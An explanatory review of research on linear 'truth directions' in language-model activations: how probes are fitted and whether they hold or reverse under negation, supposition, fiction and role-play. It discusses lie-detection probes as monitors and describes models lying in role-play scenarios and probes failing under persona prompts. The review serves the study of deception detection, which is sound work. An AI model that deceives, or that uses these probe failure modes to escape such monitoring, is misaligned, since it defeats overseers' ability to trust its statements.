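# Do linear truth directions in language models stay fixed or flip when a statement is negated, supposed, fictional or role-played?

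## What a truth direction is and what it means for one to flip

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal state along which true and false statements separate. To find one, researchers run the model on a few hundred or a few thousand sentences already known to be true or false, record the numbers it computes while predicting the next word, and fit a simple classifier to those numbers. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave detailed evidence that such a classifier can work across topics, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family. Much of this work aims at lie detection, because a monitor with access to the model's internal state could flag statements that the model outputs but internally represents as false.

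But text rarely consists of bare assertions. The clause "Paris is in Japan" is false, but a writer can deny it, suppose it for the sake of argument or build a novel on it, and a user can instruct a model to answer everything backwards or to speak as somebody who believes it. A clause's framing is whatever surrounds it and changes how a reader should take it. Under a new framing, a direction found on plain statements may still separate true from false, or it may flip and rank false statements above true ones. Early probes failed on sentences containing "not", and later experiments have found both outcomes. Nearly all of these experiments used open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the findings are limited to models of that kind.

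### Activations and the cities statements

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them, so each token has a running total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. In LLaMA3-8B, the main model in Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's *Truth is Universal* (2024), an activation has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activation to predict the next token.

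A single sentence yields hundreds of activations, and Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose which ones to probe. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements about cities, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with no label. They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. Then they copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one at a time and measured how far each copy pushed the model from FALSE towards TRUE. Copying had an effect in three places: over the city's name, over the end of the statement including its full stop, and over the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They interpreted the activations at the end of the statement as representing its truth value, and trained their probes on those at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the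 activations sometimes varied mainly by what that word was, so sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

Later studies mostly use the activation at the final token too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) gives the usual reason. An activation can draw only on its own token and earlier ones, so only the one at the last position can draw on the whole sentence.

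The sentences in the cities dataset follow the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." Marks and Tegmark took cities of more than 500,000 people from a public list, dropped city-states and cities that share their name with another, and wrote one true and one false sentence about each. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true sentences, so that the country name alone would not reveal whether a sentence is true. This produced about 1,500 sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how much a classifier can learn from wording alone and finds it close to chance on most of the true/false datasets in this literature. A probe that succeeds on those datasets must mostly be using information that the model has added to the words, but that information need not be truth. Among the cities sentences, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that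 LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a probe trained on them alone could be detecting either.

### Two ways to fit a probe, and two ways to test it

A probe is a simple classifier that turns an activation into a score. The difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, takes one subtraction. Average the activations of all the true statements to get μ⁺, average those of the false ones to get μ⁻, and the direction is

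θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

an arrow from the middle of the false cloud to the middle of the true one. To score a new activation x, multiply it by θ entry by entry and add up the products (the dot product θ·x). Scores above some threshold count as "true".

A logistic probe converts a score w·x into a probability between 0 and 1. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts w to bring the probabilities as close as possible to the labels, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average activation and leave out any constant term, so w by itself is the direction.

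The difference of means and the logistic probe can give different directions. To adapt a hypothetical case from Marks and Tegmark, suppose the activations also encode city size, along a direction not quite at right angles to truth. City size is unrelated to the true and false labels, so it largely averages out of the difference of means. A logistic probe is fitted to separate the labels as cleanly as possible, so its direction tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from city size. Marks and Tegmark added each method's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measured how far the model's output moved towards TRUE. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. With directions learned from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 in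 LLaMA-2-13B and the logistic probe scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. Findings about a model's truth direction therefore depend partly on the method used to fit it.

For testing, the field relies on two measures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly drawn true statement scores higher than a randomly drawn false one. At 1 the ranking is perfect, at 0.5 it is chance, and at 0 it is perfect but upside down. Only the order of the scores enters into it, so the threshold plays no part. Cosine similarity compares two arrows w and v with no regard to sentences at all:

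cos(w, v) = w·v / (|w| |v|).

It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible explanation of why a model trained only to predict text would have a truth direction. In ordinary text, true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near false ones, so a model can predict the rest of a text better if it represents whether the text so far is accurate. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a line. If full-sized models acquire their truth directions in the same way, the direction is related to the kind of text being processed, and a story or a liar's speech might well disturb it.

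### One false clause in five settings

Three labels help to distinguish the framings. World truth is whether a statement is true of the actual world. Truth in the frame is whether it is true given the story, supposition or premises in force. The prescribed answer is the verdict that fits the instructions or the role, whether or not it is true. The table applies these labels to the clause "Paris is in Japan", except in the negated row, where they apply to the whole sentence. For the supposition and the novel, the prescribed answer is the one for a question asked inside the frame.

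| Setting | Text | World truth | Truth in the frame | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | "Paris is in Japan." | false | false | "false" |
| Negated | "Paris is not in Japan." | true | true | "true" |
| Supposed | "Suppose that Paris is in Japan." | false | true | "true" |
| In a novel | "In the novel, Paris is in Japan." | false | true | "true" |
| Under an instruction to reverse | "Give the opposite of the true answer. Is Paris in Japan?" | false | false | "true" |

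Negation differs from the other framings because it changes the proposition. "Paris is not in Japan" is a new claim with its own truth value, still judged against the real world. The other framings keep the proposition and change the standard for judging it. A supposition or a novel replaces the facts, while an instruction to reverse answers changes only which reply is correct.

For plain statements, the three labels (world truth, truth in the frame and the prescribed answer) coincide. A probe trained on statements about cities therefore fits all three equally well, and its training doesn't show which one it will follow when they differ. Suppositions and novels separate world truth from the other two, but only an instruction or a role can separate truth in the frame from the prescribed answer. Truth in the frame can itself be ambiguous when a premise bears on another claim. Schouten, Bloem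 and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, point out that a model could take the premise as given or weigh it by how strongly it believes it. Under the second policy, a model that disbelieves a premise should give it little weight and its denial much weight, whichever of the two the text asserts.

Studies also differ in what they label as "truth". Marks and Tegmark study only truth about the world and set aside what they call compliance, as when a model told to answer wrongly places Paris in Egypt. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of fictional truths, in which "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true because it is true within the story. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) labels every sentence both for whether it is true today and for whether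 the relevant historical figure would have endorsed it. Because the labels differ, a probe can pass one of these tests and fail another without behaving any differently.

The last token creates a related ambiguity. The full stop of "Paris is not in Japan." ends both the whole sentence and the clause about Paris and Japan. The activation there can draw on the word "not", but the component along the probe's direction may not. If a probe gives this sentence a low score, it may be responding to the whole sentence and misclassifying it, or responding to the association between Paris and Japan and classifying that correctly. AUROC cannot distinguish the two. Negation reverses every label, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.05 against the truth of the negated sentences has, on the same scores, an AUROC of 0.95 against the truth of the clauses inside them. The novel raises the same problem, since a low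 score could mean that the prefix had no effect on the probed component, or that it had an effect but the component still follows world truth.

### What "flip" can mean

When researchers write that a truth direction flips, they may mean any of three things.

A score reversal occurs when a probe is trained on plain statements, frozen, and applied under a new framing, where it scores false statements above true ones, so that AUROC falls below 0.5. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, measure this with a margin, which is the score of each question's factual answer minus the score of its non-factual answer, summed over all questions. The margin in Google's Gemma 3 27B turned negative after a short exchange in which a user declared "opposite day" and two questions received inverted answers. Differences in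 wording alone can also produce a reversal. In the tests that *How High Is 0.6?* collects, a difference-of-means probe trained on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y" reversed almost completely in Llama-2-13B, with an accuracy of 0.07. A classifier that used only the wording scored 0.00, because a sentence that begins with a number in the nineties, for example, is usually true in the first set and usually false in the second.

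To test whether a truth direction rotates, researchers can train a second probe on statements under the new framing and compare its direction with the original. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) make a similar comparison for each statement. They subtract the activation that leads to a false completion from the one that leads to a true completion, once with a supporting text in front and once without, and measure the angle between the two differences. They report the change in length separately, since added text can widen the gap between true and false without rotating it. In four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two directions were almost perpendicular in the early layers and closest in the middle layers, though the angle never reached zero.

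A shift of the threshold is the mildest of the three. If a framing raises every score by the same amount, true statements still outrank false ones and the direction is unchanged, but the old cut-off is in the wrong place. Suppose true statements scored 2 and false ones −2, with the cut-off at 0, and the framing adds 5 to both. The probe now labels everything true and its accuracy drops to one half, while its AUROC stays at 1. Sturgeon and colleagues found such a shift when they applied a probe trained on raw text to statements formatted as chat messages. The absolute scores moved, but the probe still ranked true above false with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. Between layers 24 and 30 of the Llama model, however, the same probe fell to chance. Bürger and colleagues likewise found that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs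 even along a direction that separates true from false in both.

That reversal and rotation can come apart takes a little geometry. Let w be the old arrow, scaled to length 1, and let δ be the difference of means under the new framing. Along w, the average true statement then exceeds the average false one by

w·δ = |δ| cos(w, δ).

For difference-of-means probes, the order of the averages reverses exactly when the cosine drops below zero. How well the old probe sorts individual statements depends on how the gap between the averages compares with the scatter of the scores. In an invented example, |δ| is 10 and the scores in each cloud have a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 1. With a cosine of 0.2, the arrows are 78 degrees apart, but the gap is 2 and the old probe still has an AUROC of 0.92. Turning the new arrow another 23 degrees brings the cosine to −0.2 and the AUROC down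 to 0.08. A researcher who saw only the two cosines might call both of them "roughly orthogonal".

With logistic probes the cosine is less dependable still. Ying and colleagues note that in Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions, their data effectively vary along fewer than 100. A logistic arrow can have sizeable components in the remaining dimensions, where they alter the cosine and hardly touch any score. Across pairs of datasets, the plain cosine accounted for 56 per cent of the variance in how well a probe from one dataset worked on the other. They then weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

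cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) √(vᵀΣv)).

This version accounted for 98 per cent. It is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test sentences, which helps to explain why it predicts transfer and the raw angle does not. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a second probe trained on the same answers as the first, but forced to be at right angles to it, still beat chance, so two directions can both carry information about truth even when their cosine is 0.

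An AUROC near 0.5 means that the probe's scores barely separate true statements from false ones. This is not a flip in any of these senses, and it does not prove that the model lacks a direction common to both framings. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths ranked sycophantic answers (answers bent to agree with the user) barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But a probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one of them, so there was a shared direction that the narrower training sets had failed to pick out.

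### The model's own assessment

The table has no column for what the model itself takes to be true. A researcher can fill in world truth from an atlas, truth in the frame from the novel, and the prescribed answer from the instructions. The model's own assessment would be what it treats as true without any framing and still relies on when there is one. For plain statements about well-known cities, this assessment matches world truth, so researchers can't use those statements to distinguish the two. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that researchers also can't use simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish truth from what is commonly believed.

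The same data also fit other accounts of what these directions track. Sturgeon and colleagues allow that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the direction that reversed on opposite day had always tracked which behaviour was called for. Researchers also disagree about whether language models have their own assessments of what is true. If they do, a model continuing a novel in which Paris is in Japan should still internally represent that claim as false, and this representation should affect what the model does after the novel ends.

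## Negated statements and the two-dimensional truth subspace

Inserting "not" into a statement reverses its truth value and changes little else, so negation is a simple test of whether a probe detects truth. The earliest probes failed this test. By 2024, researchers had traced the failure to a second direction in the activations, along which the positions of true and false statements are reversed when the statements are negated.

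### A lie detector that failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a statement is truthful from the hidden-layer activations of Meta's OPT-6.7b. Their dataset had 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." The classifier was a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so its decision boundary could be curved and it did not define a single truth direction. To test whether it had learned more than topic-specific facts, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. It did well on the unseen topics, but nearly all of the statements were affirmative.

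Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30b and added 10,000 statements about capital cities. They used activations from three late layers and kept the best of ten classifiers for each test. Accuracy was 81–83 per cent on scientific facts, a topic held out of training, but fell to 37–41 per cent when they negated some of those facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For statements about companies, negation reduced accuracy from 72–77 per cent to 43–56 per cent. Five of the six results on negated statements were worse than chance.

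Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Their candidates included "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". The first can't be the whole explanation. A classifier that tracked it exactly would label every negated statement false and score about 50 per cent, since about half of the negated statements were true. A classifier that scores 37 per cent gets more negated statements wrong than right, which points to a partial reversal.

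Adding some negated statements to the training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new classifiers on all seven affirmative datasets plus 550 labelled negations of statements about companies. The training data included the affirmative version of every negated fact in the test, as well as other sentences containing "not", but the classifiers scored only 53 to 60 per cent on the negated facts.

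A method that requires no labels ran into trouble with the same word. Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes pairs made of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. It looks for a probe p whose two probabilities add up to 1 and lie far from one half, by minimising

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The idea is that a statement and its negation can't both be true. But a probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one also brings this quantity to zero. Levinstein and Herrmann found a probe that nearly did this in LLaMA 30b's last layer. It gave affirmative statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and its accuracy was 55 per cent. They had first subtracted each group's average activation to try to remove the grammatical difference, but the probe still separated the two groups.

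### Training on both polarities

A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. Marks and Tegmark compared the two polarities by plotting layer 12 activations from LLaMA-2-13B for the cities statements and their negations ("The city of [city] is not in [country]"). They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. True statements separated from false ones in each set, but the two axes of separation were roughly at right angles. In earlier layers the axes pointed in opposite directions, and in later layers they lined up.

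Their explanation involves two features, truth and something like "close association", the sense in which Beijing goes with China. Among affirmative statements about cities, the true ones pair closely associated names, but among negated statements, the false ones do. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can therefore use either feature, while a probe trained on both kinds gains nothing from association. So adding negated statements should help, even though they contain no new facts about cities.

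Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements were more accurate on average across the other datasets than probes trained on affirmative statements alone, mostly because they did better on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, a topic absent from their training. Training on both also produced a direction with more influence on the model's output. In Marks and Tegmark's test of whether adding a direction makes the model label false Spanish statements TRUE, the difference of means scored 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B when computed from both kinds of statement and 0.77 when computed from affirmative statements alone. In the 70-billion-parameter model, using both raised the score from 0.58 to 0.81.

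Negated statements also help separate truth from text probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B ranks France as the most likely country, although that makes the sentence false. Truth and text probability correlate at −0.63 across the negated cities statements and at −0.89 across the negated Spanish ones. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind. A probe that classifies both affirmative and negated statements correctly must therefore use something other than text probability.

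These results left open whether the model has one truth direction for all statements or a separate one for each polarity. In the second case, the better probes would have found a direction between the two.

### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

Bürger and colleagues fitted a model with two directions. They took six topics (cities, Spanish vocabulary, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors and scientific facts) and built a negated version of each dataset. They used activations over the final token in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the layer where true and false statements separated most clearly relative to the scatter within each group. Their model approximates each activation a as

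a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, calculated separately for its affirmative and negated datasets. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true whatever the polarity. The polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but towards the false ones when they are negated. Applied to four sentences about Paris, the model gives these positions:

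| Sentence | τ | p | τ·p | Position relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| "Paris is in Japan." | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| "Paris is not in Japan." | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| "Paris is not in France." | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |

Bürger and colleagues found the two vectors by least squares, choosing the pair that minimises the sum of |a − â|² over all the training statements, where â is the activation that the model predicts. They drew equal numbers of statements from each topic so that no topic would dominate.

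With balanced data, the solution reduces to two differences of means. Let δ_A be the average true activation minus the average false one among affirmative statements, and δ_N the same difference among negated statements. Then

t_G = (δ_A + δ_N)/4 and t_P = (δ_A − δ_N)/4.

Evidence that t_G and t_P tell us something about the language model has to come from how well they work on topics left out of the fit. Being able to compute them isn't evidence, because any two vectors can be rewritten as a sum and a difference in this way.

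Bürger and colleagues fitted the directions on all but one topic, tested them on the topic left out, and averaged ten runs for each. The AUROC for t_G was close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. For t_P it was close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones, where false statements almost always scored higher than true ones. When they projected affirmative and negated statements from all the topics onto t_G together, the AUROC was 0.98.

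They also checked whether two directions were enough. For each dataset, they subtracted μ from the activations and averaged those for true and false statements separately, then ran a principal component analysis on the averages. With affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60 per cent of the variance. With both polarities, the first two components together explained more than 60 per cent. The first had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with t_G, and the second 0.97 with t_P. Before averaging, the same two components explained only about 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, so most of the variation between activations is unrelated to truth.

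No significant third component appeared when the analysis also included conjunctions ("It is the case both that … and that …"), disjunctions ("either … or …") and German translations of affirmative and negated statements. A direction trained on affirmative and negated statements also separated true conjunctions and disjunctions from false ones, and adding such sentences to its training improved the separation only slightly. However, the component analysis was small, with twelve averages for each kind of sentence, and Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

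Bürger and colleagues also found some truth-related information outside the plane of t_G and t_P. After they removed that plane from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. It failed on other topics, which suggests that it relied on features specific to cities. But when they added conjunctions to its training data, it worked on conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics. Compound sentences may therefore have some linear structure of their own, though minor compared with t_G and t_P.

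The two-dimensional pattern also appeared in the base version of LLaMA3-8B and in instruction-tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters from the LLaMA2, Mistral and Gemma families.

### When an affirmative probe works, fails or reverses

Bürger and colleagues argue that the earlier methods failed because a direction learned from affirmative statements mixes t_G and t_P. Their model also implies a condition for when such a mixture fails, although the calculation below is not in their paper.

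Suppose a difference-of-means probe sees only affirmative statements. Its direction is δ_A = 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is δ_N = 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between their average scores on the probe is therefore

δ_A·δ_N = 4(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The cross terms cancel, so this holds for any angle between t_G and t_P. If t_G is longer, true negated statements score higher on average than false ones, and the probe works. If t_P is longer, the false ones score higher on average. If the lengths are equal, so are the averages.

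The invented cases below assume that t_G and t_P are at right angles. The AUROC calculations also assume that scores along the probe's unit-length direction are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| Squared length of t_G | Squared length of t_P | Gap on affirmative statements | Gap on negated statements | AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | −12 | 0.03 |
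| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 12 | 0.97 |

The probe separates true from false affirmative statements equally well in the top and bottom rows, with an AUROC above 0.99, so a researcher could not tell from this performance which of the two cases applies.

The sign of |t_G|² − |t_P|² is also the sign of the cosine between δ_A and δ_N. This could explain the axes that Marks and Tegmark plotted in LLaMA-2-13B, if the relative lengths of t_G and t_P depend on the layer. The axes would point in opposite directions in the early layers, where t_P would be longer, be perpendicular where the lengths were equal, and line up in the later layers, where t_G would be longer. In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, the lengths are probably similar. The first principal component lay along t_G, which suggests that t_G is longer, but Bürger and colleagues found that a direction trained on affirmative statements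 did not accurately separate true negated statements from false ones.

The same algebra shows why training on both affirmative and negated statements helps. If there are equal numbers of each, and half of each are true, t_P cancels because it has opposite signs for the two polarities. The pooled difference of means is then 2t_G, so the probe works on negated statements even if t_P is much longer than t_G.

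A small share of negated statements in the training data would remove little of t_P from the pooled direction. If a fraction q of the data is affirmative, that direction becomes 2(t_G + (2q − 1)t_P). Levinstein and Herrmann's 550 negations made up about 3 per cent of a training set with more than 16,000 statements. At that proportion, a difference-of-means probe keeps about 93 per cent of t_P. Their classifiers were neural networks, so the formula does not apply to them exactly, but the imbalance may explain why the added negations had so little effect.

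The product τ·p is the truth value of the clause with "not" removed. For "Paris is not in Japan", τ is +1 because the sentence is true, while τ·p is −1 because "Paris is in Japan" is false. On this reading, which is also not in Bürger and colleagues' paper, t_P always points from false clauses to true ones. It appears to reverse only when a researcher scores it against the truth of the whole sentence. An activation at the end of a negated sentence would then contain both the truth value of the sentence and that of the clause inside it.

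But one of Bürger and colleagues' results counts against reading t_P as clause truth in general. They tested number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven." These sentences contain no "not", so the clause has the same truth value as the sentence, and true and false comparisons should separate along t_P as other affirmative statements do. In LLaMA3-8B they separated only along t_G. Marks and Tegmark's notion of close association fits this result better. France is closely associated with Paris, and a chemical symbol with its element, but fifty-one is not closely associated with sixty-seven. Bürger and colleagues learned t_P mostly from topics that pair associated things, where association and clause truth coincide.

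### From simple statements to lies in role-play

Affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs, so Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector that also takes polarity into account. Their method, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), first learns t_G, then uses logistic regression to find a separate direction that points from negated to affirmative statements. It projects each activation onto both directions and fits a final logistic classifier to the two resulting numbers, using the polarity direction to adjust the cut-off. TTPD does not use t_P to judge truth.

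This made little difference on unseen topics, where TTPD reached an average accuracy of 93.9 per cent, compared with 94.6 for ordinary logistic regression, 92.2 for the difference of means and 84.8 for CCS. All of these methods were trained on both affirmative and negated statements, which may be why their accuracies were close. TTPD did better than logistic regression and CCS on conjunctions and disjunctions, and was only a few percentage points less accurate on German than on English. It also classified 98 to 99 per cent of the number comparisons correctly, compared with 90 to 92 per cent for logistic regression.

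The methods differed more on statements that a model had generated itself. Bürger and colleagues used 26 role-play scenarios that Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues had written in 2023, each with one version that gives the model an incentive to lie and one that does not. In one, the model plays an estate agent who urgently needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produced four replies to each version, for a total of 208. Bürger sorted them by hand into 49 unambiguous lies, 55 unambiguous truthful replies, 41 ambiguous but still classifiable replies, and 63 that he set aside as unclear or off the point.

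TTPD, trained only on simple factual statements, classified 93.8 per cent of the 104 unambiguous replies correctly. The difference of means reached 90.5 per cent, logistic regression 79 per cent and CCS 73 per cent. Logistic regression's accuracy was lowest on the lies, at 57 per cent, with a standard deviation of 26 points across training runs. Lies and truthful replies separated almost perfectly along t_G, with an AUROC of about 1.00, but less well along the logistic direction, at about 0.86. So TTPD's remaining errors came mainly from a misplaced cut-off. On the 18 ambiguous lies, however, TTPD classified 59 per cent correctly and logistic regression 68 per cent.

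The termites exist only in the prompt, so we can't check the agent's reply against an atlas or an encyclopedia. The reply is false in the scenario, and in such cases t_G tracked truth within the scenario, even though the role encouraged a false answer.

A probe could score well by detecting the incentive to lie rather than the lie itself, because nearly all of the lies came from prompts with an incentive and nearly all of the truthful replies came from prompts without one. Bürger and colleagues checked the cases where the model stayed honest despite the incentive, and TTPD correctly classified 82 per cent of them as truthful. Bürger and colleagues advise caution about this figure, since there were only six such replies.

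*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study by a group that includes Bürger, gives more reason for caution. It collected 8,916 replies from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight earlier probes it tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt. Using the same prompt removes the kind of difference between prompts that could have helped the probes in 2024.

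### Whether the general direction is a feature or a mixture

A direction can separate true statements from false ones without being a feature the model uses. The model might contain several narrower features whose sum happens to track truth on the training topics. For example, if it had one truth feature for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, least squares would still produce a t_G and a t_P.

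The number comparisons are evidence against that particular mixture. Bürger and colleagues point out that true and false comparisons separate along t_G but not along t_P, whereas the affirmative and negated directions each combine t_G and t_P. This makes t_G a more natural unit than either of those directions. Other mixtures remain possible, and one kind is especially hard to rule out.

The exclusive or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. Sam Marks (2024) was somewhat surprised to find, in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B can detect XORs that seem to serve no purpose. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the cities statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained probes on the layer-14 activations at the final full stop. A probe for whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not"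 was present was nearly perfect. So was a probe for the XOR of truth and "not", which is the truth value of the clause with "not" removed, or τ·p.

XOR features create a problem for any probe whose training data hold some property constant. Suppose every training sentence is in English, and the model represents both truth and the XOR of truth with "is in English". On English sentences, the XOR is the reverse of truth, so with its sign flipped it predicts the labels perfectly. The fitted direction will therefore contain some of each feature. On sentences in another language, the XOR part changes sign, just as t_P does on negated statements. Marks showed that if the two features vary equally and lie at right angles, a logistic probe gives them equal weight and falls to 50 per cent accuracy when the constant property changes. This corresponds to the middle row of the table of squared lengths.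 A t_G learned from plain statements could contain a hidden XOR part for any property that its training data never varied, including whether a statement is fictional or spoken in a role.

How serious this is depends on how long the hidden part is. In Marks's data, "not" appeared on the first principal component and "Alice" on the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. This suggests that most XOR directions are short compared with those of the underlying features. His transfer tests are consistent with this. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked on those beginning with "Bob:", but one trained on affirmative statements transferred much less well to negated ones.

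Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose claim had prompted the experiment, suggested that "not" may be different because a model needs an XOR to work out its effect. "Paris is not in Japan" is true because exactly one of two conditions holds: the clause "Paris is in Japan" is true, or the sentence contains "not". If the model starts from the truth of the clause, the truth of the whole sentence is the XOR, and t_G is the derived direction. Ravfogel and colleagues' account of why truth directions emerge would give the model a use for t_G. Accurate text contains true denials as well as true assertions, so the truth of whole sentences predicts what comes next better than the truth of the clauses inside them.

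Bürger and colleagues' transfer tests address the same worry, because each one changes something that the training data held constant. Testing on German statements changes the language, adding a conjunction changes the grammar, and using a role-play scenario changes the source of the facts. The good results make a long hidden part unlikely for those properties, but there could still be one for a property that nobody has varied.

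Even perfect transfer would not show that the model uses t_G. Levinstein and Herrmann draw on Harding's (2023) proposal that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses it for its task, and it can be wrong. They illustrate the second condition with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. A nephew who bets against every tip makes accurate forecasts from his uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes these forecasts nor acts on them. Similarly, a probe could combine a model's features into an accurate truth score that the model does not use in its own computation.

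Interventions can test whether a model uses a direction, but Bürger and colleagues leave interventions on t_G and t_P to future work. Marks and Tegmark's experiment comes close to testing t_G, because the difference of means between true and false statements of both polarities should be roughly 2t_G. Removing the t_P part made the direction more effective at turning FALSE into TRUE, which suggests that the model's output depends on t_G. But a difference of means between likely and unlikely text, with no factual statements, scored 0.70 in LLaMA-2-13B, not far below the 0.85 for both polarities. Pooling opposites also did not always help, since adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.26 in the same model.

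All of the statements in that experiment were also affirmative, so t_G and t_P both pointed towards true. Negated statements would distinguish them. Adding t_G to the activations of "Paris is not in France" should push the model towards TRUE. Adding t_P should have no effect if the model relies only on the truth of the whole sentence at that point. If the model still has to combine the truth of "Paris is in France" with the word "not", adding t_P should push it towards FALSE.

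## Negation at other layers, in other models and under other prompts

Bürger and colleagues fitted t_G and t_P at only one layer of each model (layer 12 of 32 in LLaMA3-8B). A probe trained on affirmative statements reverses on negated ones at layers where t_P is longer than t_G, and works on them where t_G is longer. If the directions' relative lengths change from layer to layer, we can't tell from one layer whether a model's truth direction stays fixed when a statement is negated.

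### From reversal to transfer within one model

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate logistic probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only affirmative sentences about cities. From layer 4 onwards, these probes ranked unseen affirmative sentences almost perfectly. On negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning that nearly every false one scored above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the probes worked well on negated sentences too.

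They also fitted t_G and t_P at each layer and measured the fraction of truth-related variance each explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling.

These figures fit the condition on lengths. Suppose that the shares are proportional to squared lengths, and that the gap between true and false is as large for negated statements as for affirmative ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions at layer 7 is then

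(0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) ≈ −0.6,

and at layer 12 it is 0. This estimate is not in the paper, but it matches the sequence in Marks and Tegmark's plots of LLaMA-2-13B, from opposed axes to aligned ones.

Poulis and colleagues therefore interpret the two-dimensional subspace as an intermediate stage of processing. On their account, the model has not yet computed the truth of the whole sentence in the early layers, is partway through at layer 12, and later represents truth along a direction that does not depend on whether the statement is negated. In support of this, probes for simple factual statements point in different directions across the early layers but in similar directions across the later ones.

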